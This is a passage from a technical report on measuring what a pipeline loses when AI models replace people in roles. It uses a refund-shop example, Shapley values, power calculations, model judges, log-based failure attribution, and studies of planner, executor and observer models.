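Handing a role to a model can save at most the time people spend on that role. In Daull and colleagues' experiments, people spent 80% of their time on the Coder, 15% on the Coach, which chooses the next program, and 5% on the Critic, so automating the Critic alone could save at most 5%. The researchers also compared ways to divide an hour between guided and automatic work. Thirty minutes of human guidance followed by thirty automatic minutes scored 42.3 on average, against 36.8 for a fully automatic hour and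 33.5 for a fully guided one. Each average comes from only three runs, with models that are now old.

Checking the models' work also takes time. *GDPval* (2025) compares AI models with industry experts on real-world work tasks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, contrasts two of its headline results. OpenAI's announcement said that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Once an expert reviews every output and redoes the failures, the paper's own estimate for GPT-5 is only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. Better models will need fewer repairs, but if a person still reviews everything, the time spent on the review sets a ceiling:

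speed-up ≤ time without the model ÷ (instructing + waiting + checking)

Lijo calculates that review time alone caps the speed-up from GPT-5 in that workflow at 3.6 times. In the refund shop, staff spend ten minutes on each refund, including two on supervision. If models take over everything except supervision, the speed-up could reach 10/2, or 5 times. But if supervision now takes six minutes because the supervisor has to open every photo and look up the rules, the speed-up is at most 10/6, or about 1.7 times.

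The supervisor could save more time by checking less. Lijo tested the effect of this with an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in short business briefs. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when it knew the drafts' true error rate. When Lijo told it that the rate was a tenth of the true one, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. The experiment is not direct evidence about people.

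Lijo compares time saved with errors let through by dividing the minutes saved per task by the increase in the error rate. If the shop saves four minutes per refund and makes one extra mistake per hundred refunds, the result is 4/0.01 = 400 minutes. The handover saves time overall only if a wrong refund takes less than 400 minutes to fix.

### Obtaining a human baseline

A shop that begins with people in every role can get an all-human baseline with little extra work by recording its results before a model takes over the first role. Benchmarks often lack a human baseline or give too little detail to interpret it. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports of 101 benchmarks for vision-language models. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and of those, one stated a time limit for the people and one stated the screen resolution. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether people scored 85% with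 an hour and a large monitor or with ten seconds and a phone.

A wider review by Wei and colleagues, described in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), also found that comparisons between people and models routinely leave out important details. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, evaluators should report the number of people tested, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. If a human baseline isn't feasible, evaluators should explain why and give another point of reference.

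### Listing the roles

Before handing anything over, an evaluator needs a complete list of roles. The following procedure draws on the cases above:

1. **Trace every handoff.** Follow one real case from beginning to end, and note each message, file or decision that passes from one role to another.
2. **Describe each role.** Record what it receives, what it may do, how long it has, and which decisions it can make without anyone's approval.
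3. **Separate work roles from test roles.** A work role exists when the system is in real use. A test role exists only to run or score a test.
4. **Look for human work that the diagram omits.** Watch a full day of runs and write down everything that people do.
5. **Match the conditions.** Give a person and a model in the same role the same information, tools and time.

The fourth step is easy to neglect because much of this work looks like ordinary maintenance. Kelley's experimenter could see participants' screens and sometimes secretly unlocked a keyboard. In Daull and colleagues' study, participants chose between several candidate programs, restarted steps and supplied passwords. The appendix to *Prototyping Multimodal GenAI Real-Time Agents with Counterfactual Replays and Hybrid Wizard-of-Oz* (2025) lists a series of revisions to the models' instructions, including one that added more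 support strategies.

Having a person choose the best run can greatly improve a result. If a model gets a claim right half the time, the chance that at least one of four independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. A person who can recognise the right answer therefore raises the success rate from 50% to about 94%, although the model is still right only half the time on each attempt.

For the refund pipeline, the list might look like this. The last four rows are jobs that the original diagram left out.

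| Role | Kind | Receives | May do | Time limit | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | outside the shop; test role in trials | shop's replies | send messages and photos | 7 days to reply | can withdraw the claim |
| Observer | work | photo | describe the damage | 5 minutes | none |
| Planner | work | description, message, rules | propose a refund, a refusal or a second photo | 10 minutes | proposes only |
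| Supervisor | work | plan, and photo on request | approve or stop the plan | 1 hour | final say on payment |
| Executor | work | approved plan | update the order database | 2 minutes | none |
| Judge | test | photo, rules, database entry | mark the outcome right or wrong | 10 minutes | final say on the score |
| Prompt writer | work | past mistakes | rewrite the models' instructions | none | affects every later claim |
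| Run chooser | work, if also used after launch | several plans for one claim | pass one on | 5 minutes | decides which plan counts |
| Rescuer | work | stuck claims | log in, restart, correct an order number | 1 hour | can change the outcome |
| Resetter | test | used test database | restore the original orders | before each run | none |

Listing the roles can show that a pipeline is less automatic than it looks. For example, models may fill the observer, planner and executor roles while an employee restarts every fifth claim. Those restarts are interventions, and the shop should count them and the time they take.

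Matching the conditions often means giving the human stand-in less information. Nushi and colleagues did not show the photo to the workers who corrected the language model's captions, because the language model had no access to it either. In *PAPEL*, the assistant was supposed to respond only to the parents' questions, but the wizard watched the family through a camera, so the children's words and actions could influence the answers. A model that received only the questions would have less information than the wizard did. If the shop's human observer can zoom in on a photo and the model gets a shrunken copy, a difference in their results may be due more to the image than to who describes it.

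### Automating the test instead of the work

A simulated customer can send the refund pipeline 1,000 claims overnight, and a model judge can score them by morning. The shop can then test more often and at lower cost. But neither is used after launch, so automating these roles doesn't save staff any time on real refunds.

It can also change the score without changing how the pipeline handles claims. The success rate will rise if the simulated customer always sends a sharp photo and the right order number, and it will rise further if the judge overlooks wrong database entries.

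A role is a test role because of its position in the pipeline, whichever model fills it. Aghzal and colleagues used the same small model to check each step of a web task and to score the whole task at the end. The step checks were part of the agent's work, because a failure could lead it to make a new plan. The final scoring was a test role, because it came too late to affect what the agent did. In *On LLM Wizards*, the model that played the participant had a test role, while the model that played the wizard stood in for the chatbot that people would eventually use.

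If the refund shop ran its judge before payment and let it block refunds, the judge would become a supervisor. Its mistakes would then cost real customers money, and the shop would need another judge to measure how often it was wrong.

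## Choosing the order and comparing the stages

Once an evaluator has listed the roles, the next decision is which mixtures of people and models to run. Each mixture is a condition of the experiment. There are three common ways to choose the conditions:

- **Cumulative replacement:** hand over one role after another and keep every handover. The refund shop might start with people in every role, then add a model planner, then a model executor, then a model observer.
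- **One role at a time:** hand over a single role, measure the result, and give the role back to a person before testing the next.
- **Every combination:** run every possible mixture. Each role has two possible holders, so n roles need 2ⁿ conditions, or 8 for three roles and 64 for six. The other two designs need only n + 1.

Cumulative replacement measures how well each pipeline on the chosen path works, and how far success falls between the first stage and the last. It can't separate the effect of replacing a role from the effect of that role's place in the order. If the stages run one after another over several months, it also can't separate the effects of the handovers from those of other changes, such as the kind of claims that arrive after Christmas. The shop can avoid this second problem by running all the conditions in the same weeks and assigning claims to them at random.

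Testing one role at a time measures the effect of giving that role to a model while people hold the others. No two models work together in these tests, so the results can't predict how an all-model pipeline will perform. Testing every combination measures the effect of automating each role under every arrangement of people and models in the other roles. It also measures interactions, which are extra gains or losses that appear only when models hold two or more roles. But people have to do each job in half of the conditions, which takes a lot of staff time.

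### A worked example

Suppose the shop tests all eight ways of assigning a person or a model to the roles of planner (P), executor (E) and observer (O). The customer and the supervisor are always people. Experienced staff agree on the right outcome for every claim before the test, and a short program then compares the final database entry with their answer. The figures below are invented; evidence from real pipelines is under "Replacing the planner, the executor and the observer" and "Replacing the customer or other participants".

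| Roles given to models | Success | Fall from the all-human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0 |
| P | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| E | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| O | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| P and E | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| P and O | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| E and O | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| P, E and O | 0.36 | 0.54 |

If the shop replaces the planner first, success falls from 0.90 to 0.84, so the model planner seems to lower success by 0.06. If it replaces the planner last, success falls from 0.66 to 0.36, and the same model seems to lower it by 0.30. A weak planner may do less damage when people fill the other roles, because they catch its mistakes. A human executor might query a plan that names the wrong order, and a human observer might mention old glue without being asked.

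Three roles can be handed over in six orders, and each order divides the total fall of 0.54 differently:

| Order | Planner's cost | Executor's cost | Observer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, E, O | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| P, O, E | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| E, P, O | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| E, O, P | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| O, P, E | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| O, E, P | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.167 | 0.247 | 0.127 |

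The averages in the last row are Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. If c(S) is the fall in success when models hold the set of roles S, the Shapley value of role i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [c(S with i added) − c(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of roles in S. The weight is the share of all orders in which exactly the roles in S come before i. For the planner, this gives ⅓ × 0.06 + ⅙ × 0.12 + ⅙ × 0.16 + ⅓ × 0.30 ≈ 0.167. The three values always add up to the total fall.

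The losses from replacing each role on its own do not add up to the total in this way. Their sum is 0.06 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.28, about half of the total. The shop could also start with models in all three roles and give one role back to a person, as Nushi and colleagues did with their caption pipeline. It would then gain 0.30, 0.34 or 0.24, depending on the role. Those gains add up to 0.88, far more than the 0.54 lost by replacing all three roles.

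The separate drops don't add up to the full drop because the roles interact. Replacing the planner and observer together lowers performance by 0.20, but their separate drops add up to only 0.10, so the pair has an interaction of 0.10. The interaction is 0.06 for planner and executor and 0.02 for executor and observer, and a further 0.08 appears only when models hold all three roles. The separate drops (0.28), the pair interactions (0.18) and the three-way interaction (0.08) add up to the full drop of 0.54. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the roles involved, which hides where it came from. An engineer who wants to fix the pipeline would learn more from the 0.10 interaction, which is a reason to examine what passes between the observer and the planner.

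Redundant roles are a more extreme case. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three agents that all give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. A test that removes one agent at a time would give each a contribution of zero, because the score never changes. Their Shapley values are 14/3, or about 4.7 points each.

### Experiments with every combination

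The same arithmetic applies when each role is held by one of two versions of a model instead of by a person or a model. In *CO-GRAFT*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) studied agents that answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia, to find out which part of the work improves when developers train such an agent with rewards for correct answers. They divided the work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search again or answer, writing the search query, and writing the final answer. Either the trained or the untrained version could hold each role, and they tested all 16 combinations on the same 1,000 questions.

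For one model, training raised the success rate from 25.5% to 48.2%. Measured by Shapley value, reasoning accounted for 40% of the gain, the final answer for 38%, the search query for 13% and the decision to search for 9%. In every model tested, the query accounted for 16% or less, so better queries were not the main reason for the improvement.

Chandradevan and colleagues took two precautions that the refund shop could copy. They gave percentages only when the total gain was at least four points, because shares of a very small total are unstable. They also checked that the software for switching between versions did not itself change the results. With one version in every role, its results were within about a point of the original program's in 28 of 32 comparisons, and within 2.3 points in the rest.

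*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025), a predecessor of *CO-GRAFT*, swapped an agent's modules, such as planning and action execution, in all combinations. It reports that combining modules with high Shapley values led to predictable gains.

### Choosing an order

A Shapley value is an average over orders, but the shop will hand over its roles in only one order and may stop partway. To choose each step, it needs to know the effect of that step given the roles it has already handed over. Lijo's ratio of time saved to extra errors is convenient for comparing possible steps. Suppose a wrong refund takes 40 minutes to sort out.

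| First handover | Minutes saved per refund | Increase in error rate | Minutes saved per extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| planner | 5 | 0.06 | 83 |
| observer | 2 | 0.04 | 50 |
| executor | 1 | 0.18 | 6 |

Handing over either the planner or the observer alone would save time, because both ratios are above 40. But once a model is the planner, handing over the observer raises the error rate by 0.14 instead of 0.04, and the ratio drops to 2/0.14, or about 14. So the shop should hand over only the planner. If it had tested only one role at a time, it might have handed over both, which would have saved seven minutes per refund but added an average of 0.20 × 40 = 8 minutes spent on the extra mistakes.

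Choosing the best next step each time can also miss a better combination. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) measured all 32 combinations of five components in an agent's instructions. It found 183 cases where a component added more when more of the others were already present. When this happens, two components can look useless separately and still work well together, so adding them one by one is unreliable.

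Time is only one consideration. Whatever the ratio, the shop might keep a human supervisor until the end to limit the damage from the earlier handovers (see "Removing the supervisor").

### How many runs each condition needs

The success rates in the example are exact because they are invented. A real test gives estimates that vary by chance. A common standard is 80% power at the two-sided 5% level. This means that the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of the stated size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs in each condition is approximately

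n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The shop needs about 183 runs per condition to tell a pipeline with a model planner (0.84) from one with a model executor (0.72). It needs about 1,030 to tell the all-human baseline (0.90) from a pipeline with a model observer (0.86), because that difference is a third of the size and halving a difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

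Interactions are even harder to detect, because each estimate combines the errors of at least four conditions. Detecting the interaction of 0.06 between planner and executor would take about 1,450 runs in each of four conditions. With 183 runs per condition, the Shapley values would be uncertain by about ±0.045, so the shop couldn't be sure that automating the planner reduces performance more than automating the observer.

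The shop needs fewer runs if it sends the same claims through both pipelines. Suppose 5% of claims succeed only with the human observer and 1% succeed only with the model. The difference is still 0.04, but about 290 claims would be enough, because most of the variation between easy and hard claims cancels out. Staff who handle a claim twice might remember it, so different people should do the second run.

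The formula also assumes that the claims are independent. Running ten claims 100 times each gives 1,000 runs, but the result may not hold for an eleventh claim.

### "No significant difference"

Suppose the shop does only 183 runs per condition and measures 0.90 with a human observer and 0.86 with a model. The 95% confidence interval for the difference extends from a gain of about 0.03 to a loss of about 0.11. It includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but small tests often miss real differences. A loss of 0.11 is also consistent with the data, and that would be more than twice what the shop can accept.

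To show that two pipelines are equivalent, the shop has to decide in advance how large a difference it would ignore, called the equivalence margin. It should base this margin on the consequences of a mistake. Handing over the observer saves two minutes per refund and a wrong refund takes 40 minutes to fix, so the handover breaks even at an extra error rate of 2/40, or 0.05. Handing over the planner saves five minutes, so it breaks even at 5/40, or 0.125. If some mistakes also lose customers, the margin should be smaller.

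The shop can then conclude that the pipelines are equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.05 and +0.05. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end. If both pipelines succeed 90% of the time, the shop needs about 620 runs per condition for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. If the true loss is 0.04, as in the example, it would need about 13,000 runs per condition for the same chance of showing that the loss is below 0.05. In that case, improving the observer may be more sensible.

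Very large tests have the opposite problem. With enough runs, a loss of 0.002 becomes statistically significant, even though it is far inside the margin and too small to matter to the shop.

### Keeping the score the same

Replacing the judge is different from replacing a work role because it changes how the shop measures success. Suppose a model judge accepts 95% of correct refunds and 40% of wrong ones. If the true success rate is v, the judge will report

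0.95v + 0.40(1 − v)

The all-human pipeline would score 0.895 instead of 0.90, which is hardly noticeable. The pipeline with three models would score about 0.60 instead of 0.36, so the fall would seem to be about 0.30 when it is really 0.54. If the shop brought in this judge at the same time as the last model, it might even conclude that the last handover had done little harm. "Replacing the judge" covers how often real model judges make such mistakes.

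The scoring rule can also change which role seems responsible for a gain. In *CO-GRAFT*, the main score required the answer to match the reference exactly. Under more lenient scoring, the final answer's share of one model's gain fell from 38% to −5%, because the training had mostly taught that model to put its answers in the required form. Both figures are correct, but the first also measures whether answers are in that form.

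The shop can keep its score independent of the handovers as follows:

1. Decide the right outcome of each claim before any run.
2. Read the result from the order database, and ignore the executor's own report of what it did.
3. Use the same scoring procedure in every condition, and hide from the scorers which roles were held by models.
4. Test a new judge on a fixed set of outcomes that people have already scored, and report its errors separately.

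If no program can do the scoring, people can score a random sample from every stage and the model judge can score the rest. The sample gives an estimate of the judge's error rates at each stage, which matters because a judge may be better at spotting mistakes made by people than mistakes made by a model.

### Finding the culprit in a log

The shop already has a log of every failed refund, and reading those logs takes much less work than running eight conditions. In automated failure attribution, a language model reads the log of a failed run and identifies the agent and step at fault.

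*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 such logs. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the decisive error in each log, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Zhang and colleagues then tried three simple ways of having a model read the logs.

Later methods are more elaborate. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentLocate, in which one model proposes a culprit and three evaluators reread the log and vote. The evaluators' comments are then used to train the first model. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model maps which steps used information from which earlier steps before it chooses a culprit.

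| Method | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Who&When | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Best simple methods, 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| AgentLocate | Who&When, shorter logs | 69.0% | 38.1% |
| AgentLocate | Who&When, longer logs | 62.5% | 16.7% |
| DeFA | Who&When, all logs | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA | 300 logs from Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The AgentLocate rows come from one small model reading each log all at once. They also rest on few cases, since the percentages move in steps of 2.4 and 4.2 points, which implies about 42 short logs and 24 long ones. A newer model alone does not guarantee a better result. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, found that GPT-5 named the right agent in only 44.6% of the Who&When logs. When they first cut each log down to its most unusual steps and the steps around them,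 the figure rose to 62.5%.

The high scores in the last row are for failures caused by deliberately inserted errors. To make the logs for *Who&When Pro* (2026), researchers replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserted one error, and kept only the errors that made the run fail (*ReCast*, 2026). The right answer is therefore known from an experiment, but inserted errors can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that in one of the systems, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the inserted error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. Models that had not trained on the labels made little use of this clue, so it probably doesn't explain DeFA's score. Inserted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

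There may not be a single right answer about which step failed, either. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts labelled logs independently and disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. In the mended lamp example, a fuller description from the observer, a request for a second photo from the planner, or a look at the first photo by the supervisor could each have prevented the wrong refund. Under the Who&When definition, the observer is at fault because it acted first, although changing what the supervisor does might be easier.

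Models that read logs also tend to blame later agents for earlier mistakes. Xia and colleagues found that they often blame agents that check or retrieve information late in a run, where those mistakes first become visible. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent blamed for reporting "no results found" when an earlier agent had written too narrow a search. Their method estimates the agents' Shapley values from logs instead of running the pipeline with different agents in the roles.

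Most of these methods attribute a failure without testing the attribution. AgentLocate's judge reasons about whether a correction would have made the run succeed, but no one makes the correction and reruns the pipeline. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that evaluators cannot tell from a finished log whether an event caused the failure or merely happened in the same run. They want evaluators to restore the run at a saved point, change only the suspected part of its history, and let it continue.

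Restoring a run exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 runs in which tools failed at random, and continued each from apparently identical copies. The copies behaved differently from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The copies agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The saved state omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

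A replacement experiment shows how outcomes change when a model takes over a person's step, which even a correct reading of a log does not show. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) comes closer by rerunning a suspected step and measuring how the outcomes change. But the same model takes the step each time, so the method shows how much the outcomes depended on that step, not what a person would have done there.

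In the worked example, putting a person back as executor would raise success from 0.36 to 0.70, while putting one back as observer would raise it only to 0.60. This could be true even if most failures of the all-model pipeline began with a poor description of the photo, which a perfect log reader would blame on the observer. The model executor may have carried out every plan exactly as written, so its log would contain no mistake, but a person in that role would have noticed that some of the plans made no sense.

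Logs are still an easy way to decide what to test first. In the one system that Zhang, Yin and colleagues examined in this way, all three simple methods identified the agent that caused the most failures, even though they were often wrong about individual runs. The shop could use a few hundred logs to pick the two or three stages that seem most likely to cause failures, and spend its staff time testing every combination of them.

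## Replacing the planner, the executor and the observer

Handing over the planner tests whether a model can break a job into the right steps. Handing over the executor tests whether a model can carry out those steps with real tools. Handing over the observer tests whether it can see what matters in a photo and describe it. People in the other roles may hide a model's failures by repairing them, as in these examples from the refund shop:

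| Role given to a model | What a remaining person may repair | How failure shows once nobody repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The executor notices that the plan names the wrong order. | The executor carries out every step correctly, and the wrong customer gets the money. |
| Executor | The planner sees that the order is still open and rewords the step. | The log contains repeated clicks, invented links or a wrong amount. |
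| Observer | The planner asks what the grey line on the base is, or opens the photo. | The plan fits the description but not the lamp. |

Such repairs leave little trace. Suppose the planner writes down order 4417, and a human executor refunds order 4471 because that one contains a lamp. The database entry is correct, so the judge marks the claim as a success. The shop will discover the planner's mistake only when a model takes over as executor and refunds order 4417. The shop can find it earlier by scoring the plan as well as the final entry, and by asking the executor to record every departure from the plan.

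### Making a plan

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of how agents fail in long tasks, separates two kinds of planning error. In a sub-plan error, the agent understands the goal but divides it into wrong, incomplete or badly ordered steps. In an action-level error, the plan is suitable but the agent takes a wrong action. In the refund pipeline, a plan that leaves out checking whether the shop has already refunded the lamp contains a sub-plan error. If the executor types £4 instead of £40, that is an action-level error.

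Model planners can also write plans that are too long. Aghzal and colleagues compared a small model's plans for web tasks with human plans they had derived from experts' notes. The model's plans averaged 5.5 steps, compared with 3.0 for the human plans. The model left out only 4.2% of the human steps but split 29.5% of them into smaller ones, and 29.4% of its own steps matched nothing in the human plans. The longer plans also led the executor to take 11.9 actions per task instead of 7.1. When the model had to write its plans in a formal language that states what each step requires and changes, the average length fell to 4.4 steps and the share of unmatched steps fell to 15.4%.

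Some of the errors were easy to miss. One task asked for cars made between 1992 and 2015, and the model planned to filter for cars made before 2015. This step looks sensible, but it drops the lower limit and excludes 2015. A human executor who had seen the original request would probably set the filter correctly without thinking about it.

A good plan can still lead to a bad outcome if the executor doesn't follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) measured how often agents kept to the structure of their announced plans. With a general-purpose executor, 22–45% of runs did so across three benchmarks, and the rate was lower for longer plans. Executors built for one kind of plan enforced its structure, but models were unreliable at choosing which kind suited a task. If a refund is wrong, the shop should therefore check whether the executor followed the plan before blaming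 the planner.

### Carrying out a plan

An evaluator can measure execution alone by supplying a perfect plan and all the necessary knowledge. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by giving models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning, so any mistake is an execution error.

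Small differences in accuracy per step matter a great deal in long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to about 693 steps.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout, but in the experiment it fell. One model with 32 billion parameters was nearly perfect on the first step, but when it answered without writing out any reasoning, its chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 steps. Sinha and colleagues suspected that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, so they inserted wrong totals into the history that the model could read. The more they inserted, the less accurate its later steps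 became. Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. The best of them at the time, GPT-5, could execute more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

A person who corrects a wrong entry halfway through such a task may therefore help in two ways, by fixing the entry and removing a bad example from the model's history. The second benefit is probably small with current reasoning models. The refund shop can avoid the issue by starting each claim with an empty history.

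Real tools cause other failures. When Aghzal and colleagues gave their model executor the expert plans, 34% of its actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of its jumps to a web address led to a page that didn't exist. In about a tenth of the failures, it had repeated the same action more than three times. When it had to write out each action and its target, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with 2% when it picked from a numbered list of possible actions. A low score for an executor may therefore be partly due to how it has to enter its actions. The model also received each page as text, while a human executor would normally see the page itself, so comparing the two would test more than skill at execution.

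### What people contribute when they stay

People who stay in the pipeline can make its results worse as well as better. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with a model agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The researchers varied whether people could take part in the planning, the execution or both. Involvement helped fix imperfect plans and execution errors, but in some tasks it made the plans worse. It also took a lot of mental effort and lowered people's confidence in their decisions. The researchers suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong.

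CollabToolBuilder, the program-writing system with a Coach, Coder, Critic and Capitalizer, scored higher with half an hour of guidance and then half an hour of automatic work than with a full hour of either. Its programs had to turn a title and an abstract into a full document, such as a survey paper or a patent, that resembled an existing one. Ten young data scientists, only one of them an expert in language models, guided the system in 60-minute sessions. Daull and colleagues also tried other ways of dividing the time, with three runs of each:

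| Arrangement | Average score | Top score | Programs generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes automatic | 29.8 | 33.5 | 60 |
| 30 minutes automatic | 31.7 | 39.6 | 180 |
| 60 minutes automatic | 36.8 | 38.8 | 360 |
| 60 minutes guided | 33.5 | 34.1 | not given |
| 30 guided, then 30 automatic | 42.3 | 54.9 | 180 |
| 50 guided, then 10 automatic | 46.9 | 59.2 | 60 |

They also ran 200 automatic trials to tune the system's settings, such as how many times the Coder may try to repair a program, so these trials don't count as further results for the comparison.

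The best arrangement was 50 minutes of guidance followed by 10 automatic minutes. It beat a fully guided hour by 13.4 points, so the last ten minutes of guidance seem to have helped much less than ten minutes of automatic trial and error. But three runs are too few to rely on. With 30 guided minutes, the average was 42.3 and the top score was 54.9. If the top score is the best of the three runs, the other two averaged (3 × 42.3 − 54.9) ÷ 2 = 36.0, slightly below the average of the fully automatic hour. Guidance also always came before automatic work, so the experiment can't show that early guidance is better than late guidance.

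The score has a more basic weakness. It is a weighted sum of how much of the existing document the generated one covers and how closely it matches that document's outline, titles, content, references and length, though the part for references wasn't ready for this experiment. A document can therefore score well by covering the same topics in the same order, even if its claims are false, while an accurate survey with a different outline would lose points. The published figures may also contain an error, because the outline and content similarities are 0.412 and 0.368 for the automatic hour and 0.368 and 0.412 for the guided hour.

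Daull and colleagues' notes on what people did are perhaps more useful than the scores. Participants knew which databases the system could reach, and after one of them supplied a missing detail, the Coder wrote working requests on its next attempt. Participants also turned vague goals into exact specifications and rejected programs that ran without errors but produced misleading output, including some that the Critic had accepted.

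The shop could write down much of this information. If a human executor knows that refunds over £500 need a second entry in another database, the shop should add that to the model's instructions before the handover. Otherwise the model could fail the test because nobody told it about the rule.

### Three models in rotation

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, rotated GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro through the roles of planner, executor and critic. Barrak tested eight of the 27 possible pipelines, each on multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks: 263 exam questions from AGIEval, 127 programming problems from PythonIO and 283 logic puzzles from LogiQA.

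The role names are a little misleading. The planner gives a first answer, the executor solves the same question after seeing that answer, and the critic reviews the executor's answer and can change it. Barrak recorded whether the answer was right at each stage. A repair is a change from a wrong answer to a right one, and a harm is the reverse.

The planners gave a wrong first answer this often:

| Planner | AGIEval | PythonIO | LogiQA |
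|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.35% | 0.79% | 15.19% |
| Claude Sonnet | 13.43% | 3.94% | 22.03% |
| GPT-4o | 40.49% | 11.02% | 28.62% |

The range Barrak highlights, 7.35% to 40.49%, comes from AGIEval alone. On PythonIO, the weakest planner was wrong only 11% of the time.

Among the executors, Claude had the highest repair rate, at 10.01%, compared with 2.28% for GPT-4o and 1.27% for Gemini. Among the critics, GPT-4o had the highest repair rate, at 5.20%. Harm rates were all below 2%. Barrak concludes that different models suit different roles, and recommends Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic.

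The repair rates are weak support for that advice because they seem to be shares of all questions, not of the wrong answers passed on, so they depend on how many mistakes each model received. An executor that fixes a quarter of the wrong answers it receives would then have a repair rate of 10% after a planner that is wrong 40% of the time, and 2% after one that is wrong 8% of the time. Claude followed GPT-4o, the weakest planner, in one of its three pipelines as executor, while Gemini never did. Dividing repairs by the number of wrong answers received would make the comparison fairer.

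Barrak also concludes that the planner matters most. This result is more likely because Barrak blames the planner whenever all three stages are wrong, even though either later stage could have corrected the answer. Two pairs of pipelines allow a more direct comparison, because the pipelines in each pair differ in only one role. On AGIEval, changing the planner from Gemini to Claude, with Gemini in the other roles, lowered the final score from 93.54% to 90.49%. Changing the executor from Claude to GPT-4o, with Claude in the other roles, lowered it from 89.73% to 86.69%. Each drop is about eight questions out of 263, so these pairs provide no evidence that the planner matters more than the executor.

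Barrak ran a simple and a structured version of every pipeline. In the simple version, each model passes on only its answer. The structured version checks each output and passes it on in a fixed format with a record of every stage. The structured version scored higher in 17 of 24 comparisons, lower in five and the same in two. The changes ranged from a loss of 2.28 points to a gain of 36.22.

The largest gains were on PythonIO, where the score of a simple pipeline depended almost entirely on its last model. Simple pipelines scored 99% when they ended with Gemini, but between 61% and 73% when they ended with Claude or GPT-4o, even when Gemini had gone first and was almost certainly right. All eight pipelines scored between 89% and 99% with the structured version.

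With Claude in all three roles, the pipeline's score rose 36.22 points, from 61.42% to 97.64%, but the handoff itself probably didn't cause all of that gain. In the structured pipelines, Claude's first answer was already right 96% of the time, before any handoff, compared with 53.54% when Claude answered the same questions alone. Most of the gain must therefore come from something else that differed between the versions, such as how the instructions asked for the answer or how the software read it. An evaluator who changes the format between roles should check whether the first role's score changes too.

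All of these experiments replaced one model with another, and none included an all-human baseline. The results can help a developer choose a model for each role, but they can't show what a pipeline loses when a model replaces a person, or how often a person would have noticed a strange plan. Mistakes were also unusually easy to repair in this design because every stage received the original question and could answer it afresh. The refund shop's executor never receives the photo, so it is much less likely to repair a planner's mistake.

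### Seeing and finding out how things work

A model acting as the observer can fail because it misreads an image, or because it sees everything but doesn't understand what an object is for. MultiNet v2.0, a set of mazes described in *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), is meant to separate such causes. One model does all the observing, planning and executing, and the researchers change one feature of the maze at a time.

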